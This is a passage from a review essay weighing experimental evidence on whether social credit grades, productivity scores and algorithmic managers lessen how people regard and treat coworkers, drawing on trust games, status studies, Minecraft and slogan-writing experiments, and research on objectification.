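| Partner's standing | Drop with opaque scores | Drop with transparent scores |
|---|---|---|
| B | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| C | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| D | 4.7 | 6.4 |
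| E | 6.6 | no estimate |

Senders had only 10 units, so a drop of 6.7 left a player with a C very little. Loefflad and colleagues suggest that people who understood the score judged others more confidently and therefore disciplined them more firmly. But most players in the transparent condition kept their A to the end, so a sender could reasonably take a C as a sign that the player had broken a rule almost everyone else kept. In the opaque condition, a third of players finished with a D or an E, which made a low letter less unusual.

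Loefflad and colleagues define discrimination broadly, as any difference in trust between people with different standings. These players had earned their low letters by keeping other people's money, so sending them less is a sensible use of the record. In Darwall's terms, they lost appraisal respect and may have deserved to. The game doesn't show whether anyone stopped caring about their interests.

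Transparency also had a drawback for the scored players. An earlier analysis of the same experiment by the same researchers, *Factors Influencing Perceived Legitimacy of Social Scoring Systems* (2023), reports that people who understood the score felt it intruded more on their privacy, and that this feeling made them less willing to comply.

### Random labels and earned scores

Visible grades slightly reduced cooperation in Genevsky's experiments. In Munich, they raised trust if people understood them. The most important difference is probably whether players could change their grades. In Munich, a receiver who kept the money lost standing, so she had a reason to return more, and senders had a reason to trust her. Genevsky's grades never changed, which isolates the effect of the label but removes the incentive to behave better, the main benefit that supporters of scoring expect. Real systems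 usually combine labels with incentives, so Genevsky's experiments probably make scoring look worse than it would be with real incentives.

The grades also differed in relevance. A Munich standing recorded whether a person gives money back, which is exactly what a sender wants to know. Genevsky's grade supposedly combined schooling, finances, status and morals. It was fake, but that can't explain why people cooperated less, since they believed it was real.

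A third difference is how many people had good grades. Genevsky's players met As, Bs and Cs equally often. In Munich everyone started with an A, and under transparency most kept it. By Genevsky's estimates, players gave more to a group made up mostly of As than they did without grades. Cooperation might therefore rise overall under a system that grades most people well and fall under one that always puts some people at the bottom. This is speculative, because people may stop being impressed by an A if everyone has one. But it matters for productivity scores because they are often ranks or percentiles, which place some workers below others however fast they all work, as in Amazon's packing room, where someone has to be 63rd.

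Other experiments on reputation fit this account fairly well. In *Effects of co-players' identity and reputation in the public goods game*, Sampaio, Freitas and colleagues (2023) had 759 people play with pre-programmed partners. Revealing the partners' past conduct lowered contributions when the partners were free-riders and raised them when the partners were cooperators, so the average effect must depend on who is in the group. *The Influence of Trust Score on Cooperative Behavior* (2019) reports that showing people a trust score increased cooperation about as much as showing them who their partners were. In *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure*, where players could drop partners they didn't like, overall cooperation was the same whether or not people could fake their reputations.

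Scoring may also make cooperation mean less to the people involved. *How Do Reputation Systems Affect Commitment and Social Cohesion in Economic Exchange?* describes a trading experiment in which people still formed close ties under reputation systems, contrary to the researchers' expectations. But cooperating conveyed less about a partner's goodwill when those systems were in place. This resembles Tirole's prediction that people get less credit for helping when a public rating rewards them for it.

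Nobody appears to have published a replication of Genevsky's experiments. *Endogenous AI-tocracy* (2023), a registered experiment that its researchers marked as completed in 2024, has a design closer to AI scoring. Groups of four play 20 rounds of a public goods game. In some groups, the players rate each other, and everyone sees a ranking after each round. In others, a machine-learning model trained on such ratings produces the scores. A third set of groups has no scores. Comparing the three would separate the effect of being scored from the effect of having AI do it, which neither Genevsky nor the Munich researchers tried to do. The registry entry describes only the plan and reports no findings. The main outcomes are contributions and earnings, so the results would cover only one part of moral regard.

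### When the score has consequences

In the experiments so far, a grade mattered only inside the game. Loefflad and Grossklags (2024) studied scores with consequences outside it in *How the Types of Consequences in Social Scoring Systems Shape People’s Perceptions*. They analyzed data from 375 people who played 18 rounds of a similar trust game. Players saw only their own scores, so they could not use them to judge each other. Afterwards, they imagined that their city had introduced the score. For some participants, a good score in this scenario brought cultural benefits, and for others it improved their chances of university admission.

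The 283 people with good scores thought better of the system than the 92 with bad ones. On five-point scales, they rated its legitimacy at 3.34 on average, compared with 2.90 among people with bad scores, and the fairness of its procedures at 3.70, compared with 3.38. Raising the stakes from culture to university admission changed neither judgment. Higher stakes did make people with good scores feel that the system treated them with more dignity, but had no such effect on people with bad scores. This is discouraging because recognition respect is supposed to be independent of merit, though the result comes from an exploratory analysis of one part of the survey. People had also earned their scores by how they played, so those who kept the money may already have disliked the idea of a system for enforcing fairness.

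These are opinions about the system, and they bear on moral regard only if they affect how people use scores against each other. The earlier Munich experiment provides some evidence that they can. In the opaque condition, players who thought the scoring was procedurally just differed more in how they treated partners with high and low standings. In the transparent condition, players' opinions of the system had no such effect. People who don't know what a score measures may rely on it more when they trust whoever issued it. Few warehouse workers know exactly what their employer's software counts as idle time, so how they treat a colleague with a bad score might depend on how they feel about the employer.

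### From conduct grades to packing rates

All of these grades already had a moral meaning. Genevsky's participants thought a C reflected a person's moral behavior, among other things, and a D in Munich meant that someone had kept more than a fair share. Thinking less of that person's character is then a small step. A packing rate has no such meaning, so observers have to make the connection to character themselves. Celniker's work on effort suggests that many people would, but the 0.9-point gap between people graded A and C who each gave $5 is a poor guide to the size of a productivity score's effect, and probably overstates it.

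In the games, people also have a selfish reason to care about the score, because a partner with a bad record can cost them money. A slow packer hurts her coworkers if they share a target or a bonus, but otherwise affects them very little. Where pay depends on the team, packers could well show the same caution that senders showed toward low-graded partners. Where it doesn't, the closest parallel is the receivers in Genevsky's trust game, who gave less back to a partner graded C even though they had nothing to fear from her.

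No participants in these experiments answered questions about moral concern or how much another player could think or feel. A version of Genevsky's third experiment could test some of this at little cost. Students would see a randomly assigned packing percentile instead of the social credit grade, along with a record of how often each packer had helped a colleague. They would rate each packer as a person, as before, and then decide how much of their own bonus to give up so that she could rest an injured wrist.

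## Experiments comparing algorithmic and human managers

Genevsky and the Munich researchers varied what people could see about each other, while other researchers have varied who judges them. In the typical design, two groups do the same task, and the researcher tells one group that a person is evaluating them and the other that an algorithm is. Both groups are evaluated, so any difference between them comes from the evaluator.

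These experiments seldom show participants a coworker's score. Participants learn only their own results, or read about workers whose results they never see. The findings are therefore about how people regard coworkers in general when software is in charge, and apply only indirectly to how they regard a coworker with a low score. Most of the researchers also measured something close to moral regard, such as helpfulness or status, rather than moral regard itself.

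### Helping coworkers

*The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that an algorithmic manager changes how workers treat each other. It first reports a survey of workers in transportation, distribution and logistics, where algorithmic management is common. Workers with algorithmic managers were less inclined to help or support colleagues, even when the analysis controlled for organization size, job satisfaction, satisfaction with management, gender and income. The survey can't rule out every other explanation, though. For example, companies may use algorithms mostly to manage jobs that people do alone, such as driving, which offer fewer chances to help colleagues.

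The researchers then ran an experiment with a German van-rental company. They paid about 1,000 gig workers from an online platform to write slogans for the company's social media campaigns, and randomly assigned either an algorithm or a person to guide and evaluate each worker. Afterwards, they asked the workers to advise other people on how to write good slogans. Workers managed by the algorithm gave roughly 20 percent less advice than those managed by a person, and their advice was of lower quality. The quality of the slogans didn't differ significantly between the two groups, so a company that tracked only output would have missed the difference in advice.

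The advice shows how workers actually treated each other, so it is better evidence than a questionnaire. But people can give less advice without caring less about their colleagues. Workers with a human evaluator may have hoped he would notice their generosity, which is the reputation motive in Tirole's model, while workers with an algorithm had nobody to impress. Those with a human evaluator may also have had a better idea of what to advise, since it is easier to guess which slogans a person will like than which ones a program will score highly. That would explain why the advice under the algorithm was worse as well as scarcer. Asking workers to give up part of their pay for a colleague would avoid this second problem, because it takes no expertise.

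In another study, Granulo and colleagues had participants read about a manager who either evaluated workers' performance or scheduled and planned their work. The manager did this either alone or with an algorithm. The algorithm lowered participants' motivation to help only when the task was evaluation. Productivity scores are evaluations, so if the result holds outside imagined workplaces, software that rates workers may make them less helpful to each other, while software that schedules their shifts should not.

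Every version of that scenario involved a human manager, so the drop in helpfulness doesn't require a fully automated boss. Another study varied human involvement and also found that the effect persisted when human managers used algorithms to evaluate people, as in the case of Amazon's packer. However, the survey found that regular social contact among workers protected against the loss of helpfulness, which fits the evidence from repeated games that a label matters less as people get to know each other.

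According to HackerNoon's *The Human Toll of Algorithmic Management*, the researchers' proposed explanation is that people who work under an algorithm objectify their coworkers, seeing them more as tools. If so, the missing advice would reflect a loss of moral regard, in line with Nussbaum's claim that people who see someone as a tool soon stop asking what she feels. But the researchers' own article mentions objectification only in passing, and only about employees who feel objectified themselves.

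*Do algorithmically managed employees feel objectified and isolated?* (Arora, Mittal and Dhankar, 2025) examines whether gig workers feel like tools, along with their isolation and disengagement from work. Feeling like a tool need not lead a worker to see others as tools. A courier who resents an app for treating her as a pair of legs may feel closer to other couriers for that reason, or she may withdraw from everyone, and her answers about herself can't show which.

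An experiment with volunteers suggests that the lack of a human audience is a serious alternative to objectification as an explanation. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues recruited 1,491 Americans to write fundraising messages for a nonprofit that works on food insecurity. They randomly varied whether a human or an AI evaluated the messages, and whether good performance earned money. AI evaluation reduced effort by 11 to 14 percent among volunteers with low commitment. These volunteers were helping strangers, so a changed view of coworkers can't explain the drop. They may have cared whether a person would read and appreciate what they wrote. They also put less effort into the evaluated work, whereas the slogan writers kept up the evaluated work and cut back on the favor.

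### Lower status for simple work

Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic management diminishes status*, studied how people see someone whose boss is an algorithm. They define status as how much others respect or admire a person. Their explanation is that people assume an algorithm can manage only simple work, so they infer that anyone it manages has a simple job. On this account, people then assume that a simple job takes little skill, and give the person who does it less status.

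The researchers ran five preregistered studies, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting data. In the first, 229 full-time employees rated the status their job gave them, then rated it again as if an algorithm had replaced their boss. In the second, 203 people who weren't working full-time compared remote data jobs managed by a person with ones managed by an algorithm. In the third, 203 people imagined that their boss at a consulting firm was leaving and that either a new person or an algorithm would take over.

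Only the fourth study had people judge somebody else. Each of 802 participants imagined that either they or a colleague had accepted a remote data job in a large organization. A person or an algorithm would assign the tasks, manage the work and recommend promotions and raises. Participants who read about a colleague then rated how much they agreed that the colleague had "a lot of status within this organization".

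The table gives average status on seven-point scales. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. Jago and colleagues don't report *d* for the fourth study, so those values were calculated from its averages and standard deviations.

| Study | Whose status | Human manager | Algorithm | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
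| 1. Algorithm replaces the boss | Own | 5.14 | 4.67 | 0.35 |
| 2. Remote data jobs | Own | 4.69 | 4.21 | 0.45 |
| 3. New boss at a consulting firm | Own | 4.21 | 3.92 | 0.28 |
| 4. New remote data job | Own | 3.81 | 3.57 | 0.20 |
| 4. New remote data job | A colleague's | 4.32 | 3.84 | 0.41 |
| 5. After a task with a real algorithm | Own, in the company's eyes | 3.63 | 3.17 | 0.33 |

All six differences are modest and in the same direction, although the one in the third study narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. With a *d* of 0.41 and bell-shaped ratings, a randomly chosen rating of a human-managed colleague would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an algorithm-managed one about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the manager made no difference. Participants in the first two studies answered questions about both kinds of manager, which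 may have encouraged them to look for a contrast, while each participant in the later studies answered questions about only one.

The evidence that algorithmic management lowers a worker's status is stronger than the evidence that it does so by making the job seem less complex. Participants in the fourth study rated a colleague's job as less complex under an algorithm than under a human manager (4.42 versus 5.01), and those who saw the job as simpler also gave the colleague less status. But both ratings came from the same questionnaire, so someone with a vague sense that the job was a poor one could have given low ratings on both. Jago and colleagues acknowledge that the causal order could be reversed in the third study.

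A better test would be to tell people how hard the job is. The researchers expect that aerospace engineers or doctors would keep much of their status under an algorithm, because people already know that their work is complex. The same reasoning suggests that learning that software supervises packers should change people's opinion of them very little, because most people probably already assume that packing is simple. Workers whose jobs are hard for outsiders to judge, such as remote data workers, could lose more status.

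In the fifth study, 202 people did an actual task instead of imagining one. They thought up names for a coffee shop in Los Angeles. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, commented on each person's first idea and scored the second from 0 to 50, with a bonus for the top fifth. Half of the participants believed that a person was writing the comments, and a 20-second delay made this plausible. Since GPT-3 managed everyone, the two groups differed only in what they believed about their manager.

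Participants expected the company to see them as lower in status if they thought their manager was an algorithm rather than a person. This gap was almost exactly as large after the task as before it, and whether someone got a high or low score made no detectable difference to it. Before the task, participants also trusted the algorithm less than the supposed person, and trusted the company less for using it, but after the task both trust gaps were less than half as large and could have been due to chance.

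The researchers ran this study before ChatGPT was released, when few people had used a language model. They note that wide use of these models since then may have changed how people respond. If the loss of status depends on a belief that algorithms can't handle complexity, the loss should shrink as people see AI do complex work.

### Whether status is moral regard

Defining status partly in terms of respect makes the findings sound closer to moral regard than they are. The algorithm-managed colleague loses admiration for her skill. Nobody in these studies had any reason to conclude that she was lazy or dishonest, and nobody did. Having a supposedly simple job isn't a fault of character, and Darwall's appraisal respect has to rest at least partly on character. Low status also doesn't imply that people are less concerned for her.

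The question in the fourth study measures moral regard even less directly. Someone who agrees that a colleague lacks status "within this organization" may be describing how the organization regards the colleague. She might admire the colleague and think the organization is wrong not to.

Status could still affect how people treat each other. Jago and colleagues cite earlier work in which higher-status people attract more support and resources, so a colleague who loses status might get less help, but they didn't measure this. The loss of status would also affect high and low scorers alike, since it comes from the kind of manager they have, not their scores.

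The fifth study did include some questions closer to recognition respect. Participants rated how likely the company was to treat them politely, with dignity and with respect. After the task, those who believed they had an algorithm gave an average rating of 4.95, compared with 5.49 for those who believed they had a person. This gap (*d* = 0.43) was larger than the one for status. However, the ratings measure how evaluated people thought the company regarded them. Someone can feel that her employer shows her no respect even if her coworkers regard her as they did before.

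### Creativity

*Research: Leaders Undervalue Creative Work from AI-Managed Teams* (Schweitzer and De Cremer, 2024) reports that participants also saw AI-managed teams as less creative and gave their innovation projects less money. The academic paper behind this finding, *When Being Managed by Technology*, describes three experiments on what people believe about employees managed by algorithms. Volunteers compared a group of employees who had a human boss with a group managed by an algorithm, as Gaskell explains in *People View Teams Managed by AI as Less Creative*.

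The researchers' explanation closely resembles the one for status. People think of AI as uncreative and assume that the people it manages are too. In both cases, observers apply their beliefs about a machine's limits to the people under it. They may well be wrong. In the van-rental experiment, workers with an algorithmic evaluator did about as well as everyone else at writing slogans, which is creative work.

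Perceived creativity is somewhat closer to moral regard than status is, because it overlaps with mind attribution. Someone who thinks a team can't come up with anything original credits it with less agency, but not necessarily with less experience, meaning the capacity to feel. People rarely think that an unimaginative coworker feels less pain, and perceived experience matters more for moral concern than perceived agency does.

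The funding decisions are a way of treating people, and Gaskell adds that similar beliefs could keep people from getting promotions or good assignments. But a manager who expects few ideas from a team has a practical reason not to fund it, so withholding innovation funds doesn't show that he cares less about its members. The harm to them is the same whether or not he does, and it is unfair if their ideas are as good as anyone's.

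### Reactions in a real task

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *Toward human-centered AI management*, argue that experiments based on imagined workplaces exaggerate how much people mind AI managers. People are poor at predicting their own feelings and tend to underestimate how well they will adapt. They have also read grim news stories about warehouses. When asked how they would feel after months under an algorithm, they may instead answer the easier question of how they feel about the idea now.

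In the researchers' survey of 488 people in the UK, 66 percent disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, about twice as many as disapproved of AI assistants or AI coworkers. Seventy-three percent were averse to AI doing a managerial job that involved understanding personal feelings.

To see what happens in practice, the researchers hired 504 workers on Mechanical Turk to take a 100-question personality test. A manager would decide whether each worker had answered seriously, and so whether the worker got a $1.30 bonus. The manager was an algorithm for 266 workers and a researcher for the other 238. A day later, the researchers deliberately gave a wrong verdict to about half of the 363 workers who came back for it, so some who had answered carefully were told that they had not answered seriously and would get no bonus.

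About 64 percent of workers took the test seriously whether their manager was an algorithm or a researcher. The two groups also didn't differ significantly in motivation, in how fair they found the verdict, or in whether they would do a similar task again. Even careful workers who wrongly lost their bonus rated the algorithm's verdict no less fair than the researcher's.

This is a good reason to be cautious about the imagined workplaces in four of the five status studies and in the comparison of evaluation with scheduling. It is weaker evidence against an effect on moral regard, because the human manager in this experiment was a stranger who checked a questionnaire and sent a result the next day. Workers had so little contact with him that replacing him with a program may have changed almost nothing about their day. They also had no coworkers to help, admire or ignore.

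The results also conflict less with the others than they seem to. The slogan writers worked equally well under both kinds of evaluator and changed only in how much they helped other people, which Dong and colleagues didn't measure. In the coffee shop study, trust in the algorithm largely recovered once people had worked with it, as these critics of imagined scenarios would expect, but status and dignity didn't. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) discusses the status findings alongside the Mechanical Turk experiment and similarly suggests that workers may adapt to AI managers in practice while concerns about status persist.

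### Lower pay without lower motivation

A later experiment gave workers a more realistic job inside the video game Minecraft (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025, *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*). In three ten-minute rounds, 382 experienced players tried to make an iron pickaxe, which requires gathering materials and building simpler tools first. A visible figure representing the manager watched them. After each round, the manager graded each worker as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid 0, 20 or 50 cents respectively.

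One group had human managers who were skilled players. Another had an AI manager that graded workers using rules about how quickly they moved through the steps toward the pickaxe. This grade is very close to a productivity score, closer than anything in the other experiments on managers. A third group had a human manager who received that AI's recommendation. The last group had a different AI, trained on online workers' ratings of gameplay videos.

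| Manager | Average wage per round | Graded "advanced" | Effect compared with human managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | 46% | |
| Human with AI advice | 26 cents | 31% | No clear change in fairness or motivation |
| AI using rules | 18 cents | 1% | No clear change in fairness or motivation |
| AI trained on ratings | 11 cents | 1% | Workers felt less fairly treated and less motivated |

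Workers under the rule-based AI earned about 40 percent less than those under human managers, yet on average they found their evaluations as fair and stayed about as motivated. The researchers attribute this to how workers reacted when a grade differed from their own opinion of their skill. Under human managers, workers graded lower than they had graded themselves felt much less fairly treated than those graded the same or higher. Under the rule-based AI, these differences were less than half as large.

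Dong and colleagues call this a "muted emotional response" and warn that it could let companies exploit workers quietly. That description is an interpretation, because the analysis covers ratings of fairness and motivation and doesn't measure anger or hurt directly. Responses to good grades were also muted, as a surprisingly good grade from the AI did less to make workers feel fairly treated than one from a person.

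The pay cut from 29 cents to 18 is a difference between groups, not a drop that any one worker experienced. Workers couldn't talk to each other, so they had no easy way to find out what human managers were paying. They could, however, compare the grade they got with the grade they had given themselves. Before starting, 61 percent of workers described themselves as intermediate, and the rule-based AI graded workers intermediate 88 percent of the time, so many got the grade they expected. The 31 percent who considered themselves advanced had the most to complain about, since the AI almost never graded them that way.

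The other AI paid even less, and its workers felt less fairly treated and lost motivation, which shows that people don't accept everything a machine decides. The researchers can't tell whether the lower wages or how the AI graded the workers caused this.

When a human manager delivered grades with the AI's advice, workers' sense of fairness again depended strongly on whether the grade matched their own. Workers may therefore feel the usual resentment toward a person who passes on an algorithm's verdict. Granulo found that human managers who use algorithms still make workers less helpful. The two results seem to conflict, but one concerns fairness and the other helpfulness. Granulo's participants also read explicitly that the manager was using an algorithm, while the Minecraft workers mainly dealt with a person. How much the packer's coworkers know about the source of her rate could matter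 as much as who gives it to her.

### Sympathy for someone else's low score

These workers were reacting to their own grades. Dong and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to take offense at an impersonal system because they don't think it means any disrespect. An observer might reason the same way about a coworker's grade, and so care less about what happened to her.

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies on hiring discrimination and found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. Their explanation is that people don't think a machine has any motive to be prejudiced. In one study, outrage rose when participants learned that the algorithm's programmers were men at a company known for sexist practices, perhaps because participants then had somebody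 to blame.

If a supervisor cut a packer's bonus because her machine kept jamming, her coworkers might be angry with him, and that anger would keep them seeing her as someone he had wronged. If software made the same cut, then with no one to blame, they might dismiss it as bad luck. Or they might assume the software was impartial and conclude that she deserved the cut, as Fourcade and Healy's argument about scores would predict. They would then react less strongly to the cut and also think less of her.

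None of these experiments tested that chain. The Minecraft workers rated the fairness of their own grades, and the hiring studies measured outrage at discrimination, not concern for the applicant who lost out. An experiment by Cui and Yasseri (2026) has a more suitable setup, in which teams of three solved a short puzzle and then an AI or human manager gave one member a small bonus. The result they highlight concerns reactions to the manager, which were more negative when an AI presented as female declined to give an award. Researchers could also use the same design to measure what the winner thinks of the two teammates who got nothing, and whether that differs between AI and human managers.

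Sympathy might not fall along with outrage. People feel for earthquake victims even though there is no one to be angry with. Jago and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that people tend to believe algorithms ignore individual circumstances. Coworkers who believe this could easily dismiss the packer's low rate as a computer's mistake, whereas they would assume that a supervisor had noticed the jammed machine and taken it into account. She would then get more sympathy for a bad score from software than for the same score from a supervisor.

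## Experiments on numbers, machine-like work and seeing people as tools

A packing rate on a warehouse wall has several features that could each change how people see the packer. It is a number, it describes repetitive work at a machine's pace, it shows a manager how useful the packer is, and it comes from software. Psychologists have studied these features separately, but no participant in their experiments saw an AI productivity score. Applying the results to scored workplaces therefore assumes that the effects still occur when the features are combined.

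For a score to reduce moral regard, an observer would have to take it seriously and start thinking of the worker mainly in terms of her output. He would then have to see her as less able to feel, or care less about what happens to her. Most of these experiments test only one of those steps.

### Giving more weight to numbers

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people give a quality more weight when they see it as a number. In 21 preregistered experiments, more than 23,000 people chose between options such as job candidates, charities, hotels and public projects, where each option was better than the other on one quality. The researchers varied which quality appeared as a number and which appeared in words, symbols or a bar. By their count, choices in 20 of the experiments shifted toward the option that was better on the numerical quality,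 an effect they call quantification fixation. The remaining experiment tested a possible explanation for the effect.

In one experiment, 1,000 people each hired a real online worker. The candidates had already played three games, on math, angles and trivia. Participants earned five cents for every trivia question their chosen candidate had answered correctly, but they saw only the math and angles scores. In one pairing, the first candidate had 8 out of 10 in math and 5 out of 10 in angles, and the second had the reverse. Half of the participants saw the math scores as numbers and the angles scores as partly filled yellow bars, and the other half saw the formats switched.

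When the math scores were shown as numbers, 66.5 percent of participants hired the candidate who was better at math, compared with 54.5 percent when the same scores were shown as bars. The format therefore changed about one hire in eight. Math scores predicted trivia performance better than angles scores did, so participants who saw the angles scores as numbers earned 6 percent less in bonuses.

Another experiment makes it unlikely that the whole effect arises because a bar is harder to read precisely than a number. Chang and colleagues asked 2,000 people which of two software engineers to promote, one more likely to advance through the company and the other more likely to stay. Participants who saw verbal descriptions also saw what the words meant in numbers. For example, "almost certain" meant 95 percent.

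| Qualities shown as numbers | Share choosing the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both | 27.9% |
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Only the chance of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the chance of staying | 21.8% |

The first two figures don't differ significantly, so numbers had no clear effect on choices when both qualities had them, but choices shifted when only one quality had a number. This is usually the case in warehouses, where software counts boxes but nobody counts how often a packer helps a newcomer. A supervisor deciding whom to promote would then probably give speed more weight than if both qualities, or neither, had a number.

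He might not notice he was doing this. In an experiment about restaurants, Chang and colleagues asked people whether cost or travel time mattered more. About three-quarters said cost, regardless of which one was shown as a number. This resembles what Nguyen calls application capture, in which someone keeps her stated values but uses a metric to apply them.

The researchers' main explanation is that numbers are easy to compare. When they replaced scores of 75/100 and 25/100 with the equal but awkward 51/68 and 23/92, the usual shift disappeared. The effect was also larger in people who felt comfortable with numbers, while actual skill with numbers made no detectable difference. Ranks such as 8th and 60th are very easy to compare, so a posted ranking probably has more influence than a raw rate such as 262.54 boxes an hour.

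These results support the first step, from seeing a number to giving it weight, and fit Espeland and Stevens's account of commensuration. The experiments didn't test whether the number changes anyone's opinion of a worker's character or concern for her welfare. The competing information, a yellow bar, was also less vivid than a coworker's memory of a packer staying late to help him, which he could weigh against her rank.

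### Doing calculations

The people choosing between candidates used scores that somebody else had worked out. In *The social and ethical consequences of a calculative mindset*, Wang, Zhong and Murnighan (2014) studied what happens when people do calculations themselves. In the first of five experiments, undergraduates read either a tutorial on calculating the value of investments or a short history of the Industrial Revolution. They then played a dictator game, in which one player decides how much of $10 to share with an anonymous partner.

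Students who had read the tutorial were more than three times as likely to keep the whole $10, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Number Crunching May Make People More Selfish* (2014). In a second game, where players could lie to a partner for more money, the calculation group lied twice as often as the reading group.

Besides teaching arithmetic, an economics tutorial may have made students think that selfishness is normal in business. But ordinary math problems from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, also induced what Wang and colleagues call a calculative mindset, in which people treat other problems as sums too and overlook the social and moral consequences of what they do. Zhong said in a release from the Rotman School of Management that calculations seemed to encourage unethical behavior "whether related to money or not", though the same release describes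 calculations about money as a particular concern.

Nobody seems to have directly repeated these games. The closest study is *Why Prioritize Personal Gain Over Principles?*, which reports two surveys and an experiment. In the experiment, a calculative mindset led people to find excuses for misconduct, which made them more willing to accept immoral help. That supports the general idea, but it doesn't show that the original result would hold up. The true effect, if there is one, is probably smaller than the original result. A threefold difference is surprisingly large for one short reading, and psychologists have failed to reproduce many experiments from that period in which a brief task changed unrelated behavior.

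The dictator game comes closer to measuring moral concern than a hiring choice does, because the player gives up money for someone who can't repay him. But the partner had no score, so the fact that players kept more money doesn't show that they cared less about people who rank low.

It is also unclear whose behavior the finding would predict in a scored workplace. Scoring software calculates each packer's boxes per hour, which a supervisor with a clipboard would have to work out himself. If calculating is what makes people selfish, a supervisor who uses the software might be less selfish than one who does the arithmetic. Reading a finished ranking might put him in the same mindset, but participants in these experiments did a calculative task, so the results don't show whether reading a ranking has that effect.

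### Watching machine-paced work

Machine-like work such as packing may affect how observers see a worker even before anyone measures it. Andrighetto, Baldissarri and Volpato (2017), in *(Still) Modern Times*, showed people a video of either a factory worker or an artisan and asked them to focus on either the activity or the person. Viewers who focused on the activity saw the factory worker as more like an instrument, and as less able to think and feel, than viewers who focused on the person. The instruction had no such effect on how people saw the artisan.

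*Workers as Objects*, a follow-up by Baldissarri, Valtorta and colleagues, reports that a written description was enough to produce a similar result. When the original researchers described a job as highly repetitive, highly fragmented or highly dependent on a machine, each description made people see the worker as more like an instrument and as having less of a mind. Overall objectification scores were still low, and people associated the factory worker more with human words than with instrument words.

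Baldissarri and colleagues suspected that participants were being polite, so the follow-up added a less direct measure. They showed 68 undergraduates both videos, each just under two minutes long. In one, a worker put parts into a welding machine, in time with the machine. In the other, an artisan made a chair from start to finish. The students then rated both jobs and both workers on seven-point scales. The Cohen's *d* values in the table were calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

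| What students rated | Factory worker | Artisan | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| How repetitive, fragmented and externally controlled the job was | 5.69 | 3.28 | 3.2 |
| How alienating the job was | 5.37 | 2.63 | 3.3 |
| The worker's agency | 4.67 | 5.18 | 0.5 |
| The worker's experience | 4.73 | 5.20 | 0.4 |

The students saw the jobs as vastly different and the workers' minds as moderately different. They still rated the factory worker above the middle of the scale for both agency and experience. The drop in experience, which included feelings such as fear, matters more for moral concern.

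The less direct measure was an implicit association test, which times how quickly people sort pictures and words. Students were faster when the factory worker shared a key with words like "thing" and "tool", and the artisan shared a key with words like "person", than with the pairings swapped. Baldissarri and colleagues report a very large effect (*d* = 1.05). Dividing the average score by its standard deviation, the usual method for a single set of scores, gives 0.52, close to the effects on the mind ratings.

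One of the object words was "machine", and the factory worker was standing at one, so some of the faster sorting could reflect what was in the picture rather than how students saw the person. The test also compares the two workers only with each other, so it can't show that anybody thought of the factory worker as an object in an absolute sense.

Students who saw a bigger difference in how alienating the two jobs were credited the factory worker with less mind, but those who saw a bigger difference in repetitiveness were no more likely to do so. The words for alienation included "estranging" and "mortifying", so some students may have meant that a terrible job dulls the person doing it. That could express sympathy, which is one reason psychologists dispute whether ratings of mind measure moral regard.

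The instruction to concentrate on the activity is the part of this research closest to scoring. A packing rate covers only output, so it may direct a supervisor's attention in a similar way. If it does, the effect should be stronger for packers than for people whose work looks more like the artisan's. However, none of the experiments replaced the instruction with a score. Machine-paced work also seems to make people attribute less mind to workers even without a score, so a ranking in a packing room might add very little.

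The students were also outsiders. In a warehouse, many of the observers do the same job as the person they observe, and they know from experience that it hurts their wrists. But they may come to see themselves as objects. *The longstanding view of workers as objects* (Baldissarri, Andrighetto and Volpato, 2022) reviews experiments and field studies of workers who objectify themselves. As with gig workers who feel like tools, this need not lead them to see their coworkers the same way.

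### Power and the observer's goals

Managers, unlike students watching a video, have a reason to care how useful workers are. In 2008, Deborah Gruenfeld and colleagues published experiments on how power affects people's interest in others. Baldissarri and colleagues summarize them as showing that people in power tended to approach subordinates based on how useful they were for reaching a goal, regardless of their human qualities. A manager can see from a ranking who is useful for shipping boxes, so rankings should make it easier to choose people this way.

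But a manager can approach the fastest packer because she is useful without ignoring her feelings. Belmi and Schroeder (2020), in *Human "Resources"?*, cite earlier research in which relationships were stronger and closer when people helped each other reach their goals. A manager may become fonder of the packer who ranks 8th because she makes his week easier. The packer who ranks 60th is at greater risk of being ignored, because he has less reason to talk to her and so fewer chances to learn that her machine keeps jamming.

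Belmi and Schroeder studied whether ordinary people objectify each other more at work, whatever their rank. In the first of seven studies, 203 people looked at photographs of six strangers. Each photograph had been edited to show the stranger either in a work setting, such as an office, or somewhere else, such as a park. Participants imagined meeting the person there and rated statements such as "This person could be a tool to get things done".

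On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 4.82 for people in work settings and 4.46 for the same people elsewhere, a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. Participants also expected to behave more calculatingly and strategically at work (5.30 versus 3.97), and this statistically accounted for the difference in objectification. "Calculating" here means weighing what one can gain from other people, not doing math.

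The statements are a weak measure of moral regard. Participants leaned toward agreeing that a stranger in a park could be a tool for getting things done, which suggests that many took the statements to be about whether the person could be useful. A kind person could agree with that. Only one of the five statements, that the person could be disposable once no longer useful, was clearly hostile. It didn't fit well with the other four in the main sample, though it did in a replication with 100 people. The results were the same without it.

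Other studies in the series give more convincing evidence about the work setting. Working adults reported on their interactions during their daily lives, and about 2,300 reports showed more objectification in work interactions than in others. In another experiment, Belmi and Schroeder nudged people to think less calculatingly and strategically, and those people objectified others less in work settings. This experiment is better evidence of a cause than the photographs because the researchers changed how people thought instead of only measuring it.

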